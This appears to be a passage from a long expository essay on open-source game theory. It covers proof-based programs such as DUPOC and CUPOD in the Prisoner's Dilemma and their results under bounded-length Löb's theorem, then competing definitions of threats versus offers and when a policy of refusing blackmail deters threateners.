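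For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved in 2019. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k characters". If the system proves, for all large k, that □ₖp(k) → p(k), then it also proves p(k) for all large k. A single proof covers every large k, and applying it to one particular k mainly means writing that number down, which takes about as many characters as k has digits. Once k is large enough, the whole proof fits within k characters.

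For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds. Both copies therefore find a proof and cooperate. For CUPOD, let p(k) be "CUPOD defects against its copy". A short enough proof of this would make CUPOD defect, so the condition holds again, and both copies defect. The regress argument fails because a proof doesn't have to contain all the nested searches. The self-referring sentence Ψ makes them unnecessary.

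A program's default action is therefore a poor guide to how two copies treat each other, because the default applies only if the proof search fails, and in these matches the search succeeds. The outcome depends on which proof the program acts on. DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation, so cooperation can be self-fulfilling, whereas only defection can be self-fulfilling for CUPOD, which acts on a proof of defection.

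Programs that randomize can also cooperate based on proofs about each other. A variant of DUPOC cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. For large k and q of at least one half, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent if q is 95 per cent.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions may work in a similar way. Two companies that have inspected each other's rules could sign a statement that both will cooperate. Even with no means of enforcement, the statement would come true if each company's rules make it cooperate once it can tell that the other will. By the same logic, two companies that cooperate only because neither understands the other well could start defecting after they let each other inspect their rules. This is an analogy, since companies don't search for formal proofs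 about each other, and the theorem depends on exact facts about what a proof would trigger.

### When the two programs meet

The match between DUPOC and CUPOD was still an open problem in 2022. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, and they described an argument that nearly works. The two programs look the same except that the words "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged, so they ought to take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

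The gap is in the proof search. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program doesn't swap them in the proof system, and statements about cooperating might have shorter proofs than the matching statements about defecting. One program's search could then succeed while the search run by its swapped version fails.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, close the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It extends Peano Arithmetic with two new symbols, one for each action. An added axiom makes one of them 0 and the other 1 without fixing which is which, and the length of a proof is its number of symbols, each of which counts as one. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore yields another valid proof of the same length. (The names that refer to programs inside a proof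 also have to switch correctly, which takes some care.)

If we exchange cooperation and defection everywhere, DUPOC becomes CUPOD and CUPOD becomes DUPOC. Every search succeeds or fails as before, and each program takes the opposite of the action its counterpart took before the exchange. DUPOC and CUPOD must therefore take opposite actions when they play each other. DUPOC cannot cooperate while CUPOD defects, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the value of k. Each program does what the other was trying to prove it would do, but neither search finds a proof within its limit.

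With the result of that match, the four pairings look like this for large k, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column submits DUPOC | Column submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Row submits DUPOC | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Row submits CUPOD | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, rearranged. If the players can choose only between these two programs, submitting DUPOC strictly dominates submitting CUPOD, and unlike in the original game, the dominant choice leads to mutual cooperation. CUPOD, which never takes advantage of a cooperator, gets 0 or 1, while the more suspicious DUPOC gets 3 or 5.

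Duclaux and colleagues also formalized their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, but it can't check whether the definitions describe the intended programs. To trust the results, a reader still has to inspect ten of those definitions.

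About 96,000 of the lines prove a fact that Critch and colleagues had assumed in a stronger form. Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length requires that the system can verify its own proofs without the verification becoming too long. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough.

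### Conditions that make themselves true

DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates if it can prove the conditional statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This program avoids the spurious proofs that came from vacuously true conditionals. When it finds a proof, it cooperates, so the first part of the conditional is true and the opponent cooperates too. The program is unexploitable, and for large k it cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC.

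The next program reverses the condition to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. The paper poses its outcome against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gives the answer as mutual cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong for large k. A proof that the program defects can be extended in a few steps to prove that *if* it cooperates, its opponent defects, because the "if" part would be false. The program defects when it finds that second proof. So a proof that it defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so although the rule sounds like self-defence, the program behaves like DefectBot and defects against everyone, including CooperateBot.

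The two conditional programs differ by a few words. If three experts can misjudge an exercise they had marked as easy, a plain-language description of a proof-based program is a poor guide to what the program will do.

### Searches that can't see each other fail

Löb's theorem helps when an action follows from finding a proof. It doesn't help when a program takes its default action because it has found nothing. An opponent that wants to predict this action has to prove that the search fails, and such a proof may be longer than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program that plays against its own copy:

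```
def antibot(their_code):
    if proof_within(k, "antibot defects against antibot"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If the program found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so the program finds no proof and defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true, but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

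This problem leaves some matches undecided. Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program's match with its copy, and Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them for large k. The other nine depend on whether some program can prove, within its limit, that another program's search fails. In each case, success would answer the open question in logic of whether a system can prove, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. Logicians know that the proof must be at least as long as some small power of n, but this bound doesn't settle the question.

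Limiting proof length also affects PrudentBot, because its second check often requires a proof that a search fails. The original version gets this proof from the stronger proof system, but when length is limited there is no stronger system to use, only a larger limit. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both checks. It defects against DefectBot and exploits CooperateBot as intended. When it plays its copy or DUPOC, either both programs cooperate or both defect, depending on the answer to the open question. PrudentBot's most attractive results therefore hold for idealised agents with unlimited proofs, but nobody has established them for this version.

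### The cost of looking for proofs

Running the programs can be impractical even where theorists know the outcome. The simplest search goes through all strings of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a proof. With 100 possible characters, every additional character in the proof multiplies the work by about 100. Finding a proof of even a few dozen characters would take far too long, and the limit above which two DUPOCs cooperate is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches.

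Critch and colleagues reply that the programs don't have to search so blindly. Löb's theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program considers proofs. If the programmers put the proof of mutual cooperation at the top of the list, two DUPOCs find it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. This works well if each programmer knows roughly what the other will write. The more freedom the programmers have, the less likely a prepared proof is to fit, and the more searching the programs must do. Writing a DUPOC that cooperates with its copy on an ordinary computer, using the search methods of existing proof software, was an open problem in 2022.

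Limiting proofs to k characters also brings back some of the sensitivity to how a program is written that using proofs was supposed to remove. Adding a thousand pointless lines to a program doesn't change its policy, but it can make the shortest proof that the program cooperates longer than k characters, and DUPOC then defects. A player who expects to meet DUPOC therefore has a reason to write code that is easy to analyse as well as cooperative.

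Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, proof-based programs have the same problem as copy-checking ones. They can prove that they will honour an agreement, but the proofs don't determine which agreement it should be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot has a single outcome to aim for, because mutual cooperation is the obvious improvement on mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues note that when a game has several outcomes that both players prefer to a breakdown, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn it into a problem of coordination or bargaining.

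## Can a threat be recognised without modelling the player who makes it?

A player that bargains may want to accept good trades but not give in to threats, so it has to tell the two apart. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (Nesov, 2010), a short LessWrong post, discusses how it could. People usually compare a proposal with a baseline, meaning what would happen if the other player did nothing. A threat leaves the target with two options that are both worse than the baseline, while a trade leaves it with something better. But by the time the target has to choose, the other player has already made its proposal, so the baseline can no longer happen. Nesov writes that "abstaining from doing harm looks exactly like doing good" if the target looks only at the outcomes still open to it.

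*Factors of extortion scenarios* also argues that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both cases, each player prefers a deal to a breakdown, such as a lost sale in trade or a bombed car in extortion.

Nesov himself guessed that there may be no such property. A proposal might feel like "blackmail" to a mind because the mind has concluded, by reasoning it can't observe, that it should refuse. The advice never to give in to blackmail would then give almost no guidance, because the whole difficulty is in deciding which proposals count as blackmail.

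### Two older answers

Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, modelled a threat as a game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener accepts or punishes. Suppose a vandal tells the owner of a car to pay him 6 or he will smash the window. Smashing it would cost the owner 9, and it would cost the vandal 1 because he might get caught. The vandal's payoff comes first:

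| | Vandal accepts | Vandal punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner complies | 6, −6 | 5, −15 |
| Owner resists | 0, 0 | −1, −9 |

If the owner resists, the vandal gets 0 by walking away and −1 by smashing the window, so carrying out the threat would leave him worse off. Ellsberg thought threats were generally implausible for this reason. With the payoffs in this game, the owner should pay only if the probability that the vandal smashes the window after a refusal is above two thirds. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat more plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something that he forfeits by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or be or appear irrational. This analysis covers how threats succeed in a game where Ellsberg had already decided which player was the threatener.

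As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains, someone making a threat or an offer proposes to bring about some consequence if and only if the recipient acts in a certain way. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company. In his essay "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat would leave the recipient worse off than this baseline, and an offer would not. Nozick doesn't require that carrying out a threat would leave the threatener worse off.

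"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, quotes Nozick's example of an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. This test doesn't require knowing how the owner makes decisions, but someone has to supply the baseline.

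### A definition without a baseline

Under Nesov's post, a commenter who signs as FAWS offered a definition that never mentions a baseline. Agent 1 chooses between A and B, and agent 2 between C and D. Agent 1 announces that it will do A if agent 2 does C, and B if agent 2 does D. FAWS assumes that the agents' preferences between combinations depend only on how they value the individual options, so we can give each option a number and add them up. In every case below, both agents prefer B with D to A with C:

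| | Agent 1's preferences | Agent 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 makes an offer | A > B, C < D | A < B, C > D |
| Agent 1 makes a threat | A < B, C < D | A < B, C > D |
| Agent 1 gives in to a threat | A > B, C < D | A < B, C < D |

FAWS also lists the mirror image of each case, with A and B exchanged and C and D exchanged.

For an offer, take a seller who values her car at 4 and asks 6 for it, and a buyer who values it at 9. For a threat, take the vandal again:

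| | Seller | Buyer | Vandal | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the car / smash the window | 4 | 0 | −1 | −9 |
| B: hand over the car / leave the window alone | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C: don't pay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: pay | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |
| A with C | 4 | 0 | −1 | −9 |
| B with D | 6 | 3 | 6 | −6 |

The buyer and the owner satisfy the same inequalities, since each can pay 6 to be 9 better off, a net gain of 3. Only the proposers' preferences differ. If not paid, the seller would rather keep her car, while the vandal would rather leave the window alone. The target therefore can't classify a proposal from its own payoffs alone and has to know which of two options the other player prefers. That preference is part of the other player's payoffs and doesn't depend on the algorithm that player uses to choose.

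*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. Such accounts typically need a baseline. FAWS instead locates the difference on the proposer's side and notes that the definition contains no "default".

However, the ranking of A and B can largely replace a baseline. If payoffs are additive, the option that agent 1 prefers is also what it would do if it could not influence agent 2. The seller would keep the car and the vandal would leave the window alone. *Coercive Offers* describes a scheme, proposed by Steiner in 1975, that includes this comparison explicitly. Steiner ranks three outcomes from the target's point of view: complying, refusing, and what would have happened without the proposal. For the buyer, these are worth 3, 0 and 0. Refusing leaves the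 buyer where he was and complying is better, so the proposal is an offer. For the owner, they are worth −6, −9 and 0. Having no proposal is best and refusing is worst, so the proposal is a threat.

*Coercive Offers* objects that people also make offers the recipient would rather refuse. If the seller asked 12, buying would be worth −3, but she would still be making an offer. FAWS's inequalities also leave out such cases, because they cover only proposals that both agents would rather complete than see break down.

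A harder case for FAWS is an employer who tells workers that the company will close if they vote for a union. The *Coercion* (2026) handout on Nozick distinguishes several versions. An employer who would rather stay open but commits to closing to influence the vote is making a threat. One who would close anyway after such a vote, and only wants to inform the workers, is giving a warning. This second employer prefers closing if the union wins and staying open if it loses, so the ranking of A and B depends on what the workers do, which FAWS's assumption rules out. A natural repair is to compare A and B only when agent 2 refuses. That separates these two employers, but it doesn't separate the second from one who would also close anyway but announces it to sway the vote. Whether this third employer is making a threat is disputed, and the answer depends on motives that the payoffs don't include.

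Another commenter pointed out that punishing criminals counts as a threat on FAWS's definition, since imprisonment leaves the state worse off as well as the prisoner. FAWS wasn't sure this was a problem, and suggested calling all such proposals threats and keeping "blackmail" for those that social conventions don't legitimise. The reply was that this at least unpacked the concept of a default into that of social conventions.

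### Nesov's objection and its retraction

Nesov replied to FAWS's definition that one agent's decision depends on the other's algorithm, and said the definition showed explicit dependence bias. Someone else doubted this was relevant. A kidnapper's ransom demand still looks different from an offer to buy a car, even if the parties have spelt out every dependence between them.

FAWS denied the bias for three reasons. First, the definition does not include a prediction of how the negotiation will end, so favouring one dependence could not distort such a prediction. Second, the definition describes only what agent 1 communicates, and a threatener has every reason to make the stated link look inescapable, whether or not it is real. Third, agent 2 has to understand conditional announcements even if it has no concept of blackmail. How agent 2 models the link may affect whether the threat succeeds,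 but shouldn't affect whether it can recognise the relative payoffs.

Nesov then retracted the objection. He wrote that he hadn't been thinking clearly, that the case could still be an instance of the bias, and that he would keep working on the question with no deadline.

The retraction seems right. "A < B" ranks two options for the vandal. Its truth doesn't depend on what he would have done if he had met a different owner, so a hidden link between the players can't make it false.

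Nesov made a similar objection to another commenter, Will Sawin, this time with certainty. Sawin had described refusing to give in as a policy of taking "sacrificial actions" in a certain class of situations. Such a policy can benefit the agent if it leads others to expect it. To test whether an action is sacrificial, Sawin changes only that action and checks whether the agent's payoff falls. Nesov replied that this test isn't well defined, because the other player's action may be linked to the agent's, in which case the agent can't assume it stays fixed.

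The owner's payoffs from paying and refusing show how much depends on what stays fixed:

| What stays fixed | Owner pays | Owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The vandal's action: he leaves the window alone | −6 | 0 |
| The vandal's action: he smashes the window | −15 | −9 |
| The vandal's policy: he smashes it only after a refusal | −6 | −9 |
| The vandal's algorithm: he threatens only owners who would pay, and predicts them correctly | −6 | 0 |

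Refusing is a sacrifice only if the policy is held fixed. If either action or the algorithm is held fixed instead, the owner gains 6 by refusing. Sawin could repair his definition by stating that he means the policy. He has to specify what is held fixed, because "sacrificial" describes what would happen if the owner acted differently. FAWS's inequalities only rank outcomes, so they don't require this choice.

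### Where the baseline comes from

Classifying a proposal is routine if someone supplies the payoffs and a baseline. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong lists the conditions for extortion. The victim's surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and leave the victim worse off than the baseline. Carrying out the threat must leave both players worse off than the baseline, and must be worse for the extorter than dropping it. The vandal's proposal meets all of these conditions.

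Armstrong thinks extortion is hard to identify in real life largely because people disagree about the baseline. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the baseline to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be a world in which countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. The baseline is also unclear if one person has all the water and another has all the food. Both will die unless they trade, but it is unclear whether death for both can be the baseline if neither would ever let it happen. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes two superpowers in a contest with no clear default state, where extortion and brinkmanship amount to the same thing.

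Armstrong's earlier story about a Countess and a Baron gives counterexamples to a reasonable-sounding definition of blackmail. Under this definition, the Baron is blackmailing the Countess if he does something that leaves him worse off, that makes sense only if it pushes her into doing something for him, and that she would rather he couldn't do. The definition fits the opening case, in which he arranges to publish their love letters, embarrassing them both, unless she gives him a vase. But it also fits a case in which she owns the left one of a pair of winged sandals and he sets out to buy the right one, which he has no use for, to resell it to her at a higher price. It fits, too, if he has a new sandal made by a god who will then be too busy to take her order. Even his decision not to give her the sandal as a gift seems to count.

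FAWS's inequalities don't settle the sandal case either, because the definition needs a strict preference and the Baron, once he owns the sandal, is indifferent between keeping it and handing it over. Steiner's comparison gives different answers depending on whether the baseline is set before or after the Baron buys the sandal. Suppose the pair is worth 50 silver pieces to the Countess, a shop would have sold her the missing sandal for 10, and the Baron asks for 20. After his purchase, she gains 30 by paying and nothing by refusing. She would also gain nothing without his proposal, so he is making an offer. Before his purchase, she could have gained 40 by going to the shop. Both of her options are worse than that baseline, so he is making a threat.

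According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Zimmerman's answer would favour the earlier date. He imagines an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone there from building a boat. Zimmerman takes the baseline to be what the worker would face without this interference, so he calls the offer coercive. The encyclopedia's author suggests that the dispute may be mostly verbal, since the coercion seems to lie in blocking the boats rather than in offering the job.

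Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline for a different reason. According to the *Coercion* (2026) handout on Frankfurt, a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, yet he is only making a poorer offer. Michael Gorr asked why Nozick counted the recipient's preferences only when the baselines diverge, and let them count in every case. But most workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so by that baseline, warning an idle worker of dismissal is a coercive threat.

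These baselines rely on norms, past regularities, the target's wishes, or what the surroundings would offer without the proposer's interference, so none of them requires a model of how the proposer decides. Players may disagree about all of these, and reading each other's code wouldn't settle the disagreement.

One baseline from the thread under Nesov's post does require modelling the player who makes the threat. The baseline is what that player would do if it didn't expect the target to respond to incentives. Suppose a child is drowning and a bystander demands $1,000 to pull her out. A bystander who would otherwise have saved her for free is making a threat, while one who doesn't care about children is selling a service. Both make the same demand, so the target has to work out what each would have done on meeting someone who didn't respond to incentives. If the payoffs can be added together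 and the bystander maximises the total, FAWS's ranking of A and B gives the answer. Otherwise, the target needs to know the bystander's policy for a situation that never arose.

Sawin objected that an agent that doesn't respond to incentives isn't well defined, and asked whether it responds to a random number generator instead. The commenter who proposed the test had also noticed that if people apply it, a vandal has a reason to cultivate a taste for smashing windows, because his threats then count as offers to refrain. But he wouldn't have acquired the taste if he hadn't expected owners to respond to incentives. To recognise the threat, an owner has to know how the vandal acquired his preferences, so in this case even knowing the payoffs isn't enough to classify the proposal.

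Nesov's deeper worry applies to any baseline that describes what the proposer would otherwise have done. If the proposer's algorithm makes the proposal, then a world in which that algorithm doesn't make it is logically impossible, like the $1,001,000 outcome in Newcomb's problem. One participant suggested imagining the nearest possible world, in which a single change to the proposer's brain stops it from making the proposal. Nesov asked why a similar world should matter to a choice in this one. The worry seems less serious when the baseline is used only to classify proposals, because a moral baseline can serve as a standard even if it could never have occurred. But a target that refuses in order to bring the baseline about needs to know whether its refusal is connected to that baseline.

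### Choosing a response

A player who recognises a proposal as a threat still has to decide whether to refuse it. The vandal's promise to leave the window alone if the owner pays is easy to believe, because smashing it would leave him 1 worse off. For the same reason, the owner can doubt that he would smash it if she refused. The seller will certainly keep her car if the buyer refuses, but her promise to hand it over is doubtful, because she would be 4 better off keeping it once he has paid.

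Both targets therefore have to predict whether the proposer will do something it would rather not do when the time comes. The owner should pay if the vandal is more than two thirds likely to carry out his threat, and the buyer should pay if the seller is more than two thirds likely to deliver. The payoffs don't determine these probabilities, because a proposer that reconsiders will neither punish nor deliver, while a program that runs as written will do whatever it announced.

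*Credible Threats* (2025) gives an example in which beliefs can make a threat credible. The target of the threat can share, which gives it 7 and the threatener 13, or grab. After a grab, the threatener can accept 3, which leaves the target with 17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A threatener that cares only about these payoffs would accept the 3, so its threat to punish isn't credible. But a grab can frustrate a threatener enough that it prefers to punish. A grab is more frustrating if the threatener thinks the target believed the threat, and this can make the threat credible. Two threateners with the same material payoffs may therefore act differently because they hold different beliefs about what the target believes.

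Nesov proposed a test that doesn't use payoffs. Under this test, you are being blackmailed when you wish the situation weren't happening, and the correct response is whatever makes such situations least likely. Armstrong objected that the idea also fits the threatener. Someone who threatens to set off nuclear weapons that would doom both sides is also accepting a terrible outcome in one situation to make that situation less likely. Nesov answered that the threatener could also choose not to threaten, whereas the victim can affect only how likely the situation is. Armstrong asked for a worked example but didn't get one.

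Wishing for a better option is also too weak a test for a threat. Nesov, for example, said he would rather have free internet access and a gift of $1,000 than a choice between providers. A commenter replied that a company gains nothing by giving free service to someone who refuses to pay, and a threatener gains nothing by making a costly threat against someone who won't give in. Someone known to refuse therefore gets no internet access, but may avoid having a window broken.

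This reply assumes that the threatener takes the target's likely response into account. A vandal who threatens every owner and always carries out his threats will smash the window of an owner who refuses, so that owner loses 9 instead of 6. FAWS's inequalities correctly classify his proposal as a threat, but they don't distinguish him from a vandal who threatens only owners he expects to pay. To choose a response, the owner has to know which of these algorithms the vandal uses.

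## When does a policy of refusing prevent a threat from being made?

Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, his reconstruction of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, puts numbers on a threat by someone who predicts how his target will respond. A baron and a countess have had an affair that would disgrace them both, and the baron can demand money for his silence. His payoff comes first:

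| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Exposure leaves each of them 100 worse off, and a payment moves 10 from her to him. If they chose at the same time, he would stay silent and she would not pay, because whatever the other does, he gains 100 by staying silent and she saves 10 by not paying.

The baron does better if he can choose a tactic, meaning a response to each of her two options. He has four tactics, and the countess, who can only pay or not pay, has a best reply to each:

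| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "anti-blackmail" | reveal | stay silent | don't pay | 0, 0 |
| "blabbermouth" | reveal | reveal | don't pay | −100, −100 |
| "not-a-word" | stay silent | stay silent | don't pay | 0, 0 |
| "blackmail" | stay silent | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |

Only the last tactic makes paying her best reply, because she then loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. The baron picks it and gains 10 without revealing anything. Armstrong points out that the harm to the baron himself then no longer matters. The baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace, and if he could commit to it, he would never have to do it. A commenter replied that this assumes the hard part is already solved, since it is extremely difficult to commit credibly to something you would clearly rather not do.

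### What the countess takes as fixed

The baron's choice depends on a prediction of the countess, and hers on a prediction of the baron, which looks like an endless regress. Armstrong's baron cuts it short. When he considers a tactic, he assumes that she already knows he has adopted it. In simplified form, the two programs are:

```
def countess(tactic):
    return max(["pay", "don't pay"],
               key=lambda reply: countess_payoff(tactic, reply))

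def baron(countess):
    return max(TACTICS,
               key=lambda tactic: baron_payoff(tactic, countess(tactic)))
```

Each program picks the option with the highest payoff. The baron's program takes the countess's program as input and tries all four tactics on it. The countess's program takes the baron's tactic as input and treats it as fixed, so it doesn't check whether he would have chosen a different tactic if she were going to reply differently.

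The baron and the countess have exchanged source code, but Armstrong still calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", which suggests that the baron knows more. One commenter thought the advantage was instrumental rather than epistemic. The countess can even speculate about what else the baron could do, as long as both know that her speculations will never affect her decision.

Two players can't both have this advantage over each other, because each would have to adjust to the other's tactics while the other correctly assumed that those tactics were being taken as fixed. But a third player can have it over the baron. The countess's brother, an archduke, could announce that he will shoot the baron for choosing "blackmail" or "blabbermouth" and leave him alone otherwise. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage, because it makes the contents of box 2 depend on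 the agent's choice, and the agent has to accept that rule as given.

Now give the countess a different program:

```
def refusing_countess(tactic):
    return "don't pay"
```

When the Countess refuses to pay, the baron's program is the same as before, but his four tactics bring him 0, −100, 0 and −100. He picks one that keeps the affair secret, and she loses nothing. Yudkowsky made this correction in a comment on the post. He wrote that the workshop had concluded only that "a Countess designed a particular way can be blackmailed", and that she could simply decide not to pay, whatever the baron does. He thought the most likely general rule was "respond to offers, not to threats". A commenter noted in reply that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably does this.

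Suppose the baron is unsure which countess he faces and expects payment with probability p. If he threatens and always carries out his threats, he gains 10 when she pays and loses 100 when she doesn't. Silence brings him 0, so threatening is better only if

```
10p − 100(1 − p) > 0,   that is,   p > 10/11
```

If the threatener would lose 100 by carrying out the threat, he has to be about 91 per cent sure that the target will give in. Any doubt also makes extravagant threats riskier for him. If he would lose 1,000, he has to be more than 99 per cent sure.

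A threat is harder to deter when carrying it out costs the threatener little. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy all of his $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself. She should threaten him if the chance that he pays is above one third. If Bob is certain to retaliate when she carries out the threat, at a cost of $2,000 to her and $1,000 to himself, that chance must be above 5/7. But if she threatens without considering what Bob will do, the prospect of retaliation doesn't protect him, and refusing costs him $11,000 instead of $10,000.

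### Barons who threaten whatever she does

Some threateners don't predict how their targets will respond, so a policy of refusing can't prevent their threats by influencing a prediction. A commenter under Armstrong's post asked, for example, what you would do if a "jumble of wires" blackmailed you.

Suppose that a share r of barons threaten every countess and always carry out the threat if she refuses. The rest read her policy correctly and threaten only if she would pay. A countess whose policy is to pay hears from all of them, so paying costs her 10. A countess whose policy is to refuse hears only from the first group, so refusing costs her 100r on average. Refusing is better if

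```
100r < 10,   that is,   r < 1/10
```

If one baron in twenty threatens regardless of her policy, she loses 5 on average by refusing, which is less than the 10 she would lose by paying. If one in five does, her average loss from refusing rises to 20, so she should pay. She should refuse only when the share of barons who threaten regardless is below the demand divided by the harm, which is one in ten here. If the demand were 50 instead of 10, she should refuse even if almost half of all barons threatened regardless.

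Some of these barons may be bluffing. If only half of them carry out the threat, refusing costs 50r and the limit on r rises to 1/5. A baron who reconsiders after she refuses would never reveal the affair, because revealing it costs him 100. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that targets might ignore threats from pure causal decision theorists for this reason. The limit also rises to 1/5 if each payment invites further demands that cost the countess another 10.

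A baron can belong to the first group even if he makes good predictions. The philosopher Will MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor in Newcomb's problem needn't run or represent the agent's algorithm. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A baron might similarly threaten a countess because countesses from her part of the country usually pay. He may be right nine times out of ten, but her policy has no effect on his forecast, so he threatens her even if her policy is to refuse.

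### Errors in the baron's model

Even barons who examine her policy can misread it. Suppose first that all barons try to read it, and that each succeeds with probability a, whether she is a payer or a refuser. If she is a payer, they threaten her with probability a, which costs her 10a on average. If she is a refuser, only those who misread her policy threaten her, which costs her 100(1 − a) on average. Refusing is therefore better if a is greater than 10/11. A baron has to be equally sure that she will pay before threatening her, because exposure would cost them both the same amount.

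With both kinds of baron, refusing is better if

```
100[ r + (1 − r)(1 − a) ]  <  10[ r + (1 − r)a ]
```

The left side is the average cost of refusing and the right side the average cost of paying. Solving for r gives the largest share of unconditional threateners that a policy of refusing can tolerate:

| Accuracy of the barons who read her policy | Refusing is better if r is below |
|---|---|
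| 100% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
| 92% | 1.3% |
| 90% | never |

At 90 per cent accuracy, a policy of paying is better even if every baron tries to read her.

However, this assumes that a baron always acts on his reading, and he may do better to distrust it. Suppose his readings are 95 per cent accurate and only one countess in ten pays. Among 1,000 countesses, he correctly identifies 95 of the 100 payers and mistakes 45 of the 900 refusers for payers. When he thinks he has found a payer, he is therefore right in only 95 cases out of 140, or 68 per cent. He needs 91 per cent, so he makes no threats. He would start making them only if more than about 34 per cent of countesses paid. Widespread refusal therefore protects both the refusers he would mistake for payers and the few countesses who would have paid.

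### Refusing once the threat has arrived

So far the countess has chosen her policy before any baron approaches her. The case is harder when she already has a baron's letter in hand. If she is certain that he will do as he says, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing.

*Functional Decision Theory* defends refusing even when the threatener can't relent. In its "Mechanical Blackmail" problem, a threatener has written a program that will publish damaging information, costing her and her target $1,000,000 each. Once she starts the program, only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

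Causal and evidential agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Yet both would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. A functional agent refuses without having bound herself. She reasons that if her decision procedure returned "pay" on seeing the letter, she would receive the letter and lose $1,000, whereas if it returned "refuse", the threatener would predict the refusal and never start the program.

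If the threatener sometimes wrongly predicts payment, the functional agent weighs the cost of those errors. At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average, so she refuses, even though the letter in her hand shows that the threatener has made an error this time. She would pay at any rate above 0.1 per cent. (The paper says that she pays at 0.011 per cent, apparently a slip for 0.11 per cent, since an error rate of 0.011 per cent costs her only $110 on average.)

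Parfit discussed a similar policy in *Reasons and Persons*. A comment under *The Blackmail Equation* summarises his discussion of "threat-fulfillers", who carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off, and "threat-ignorers", who disregard threats. Parfit favours being a threat-ignorer in a world where everyone can see each other's dispositions. But he doesn't infer that ignoring a particular threat is rational just because the disposition is worth having, as his story of the bomb and the coconut shows.

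Schwarz emphasizes this distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is extremely reliable at predicting how people respond to threats. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't build a reputation. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that refusers rarely receive such threats, because you have already received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

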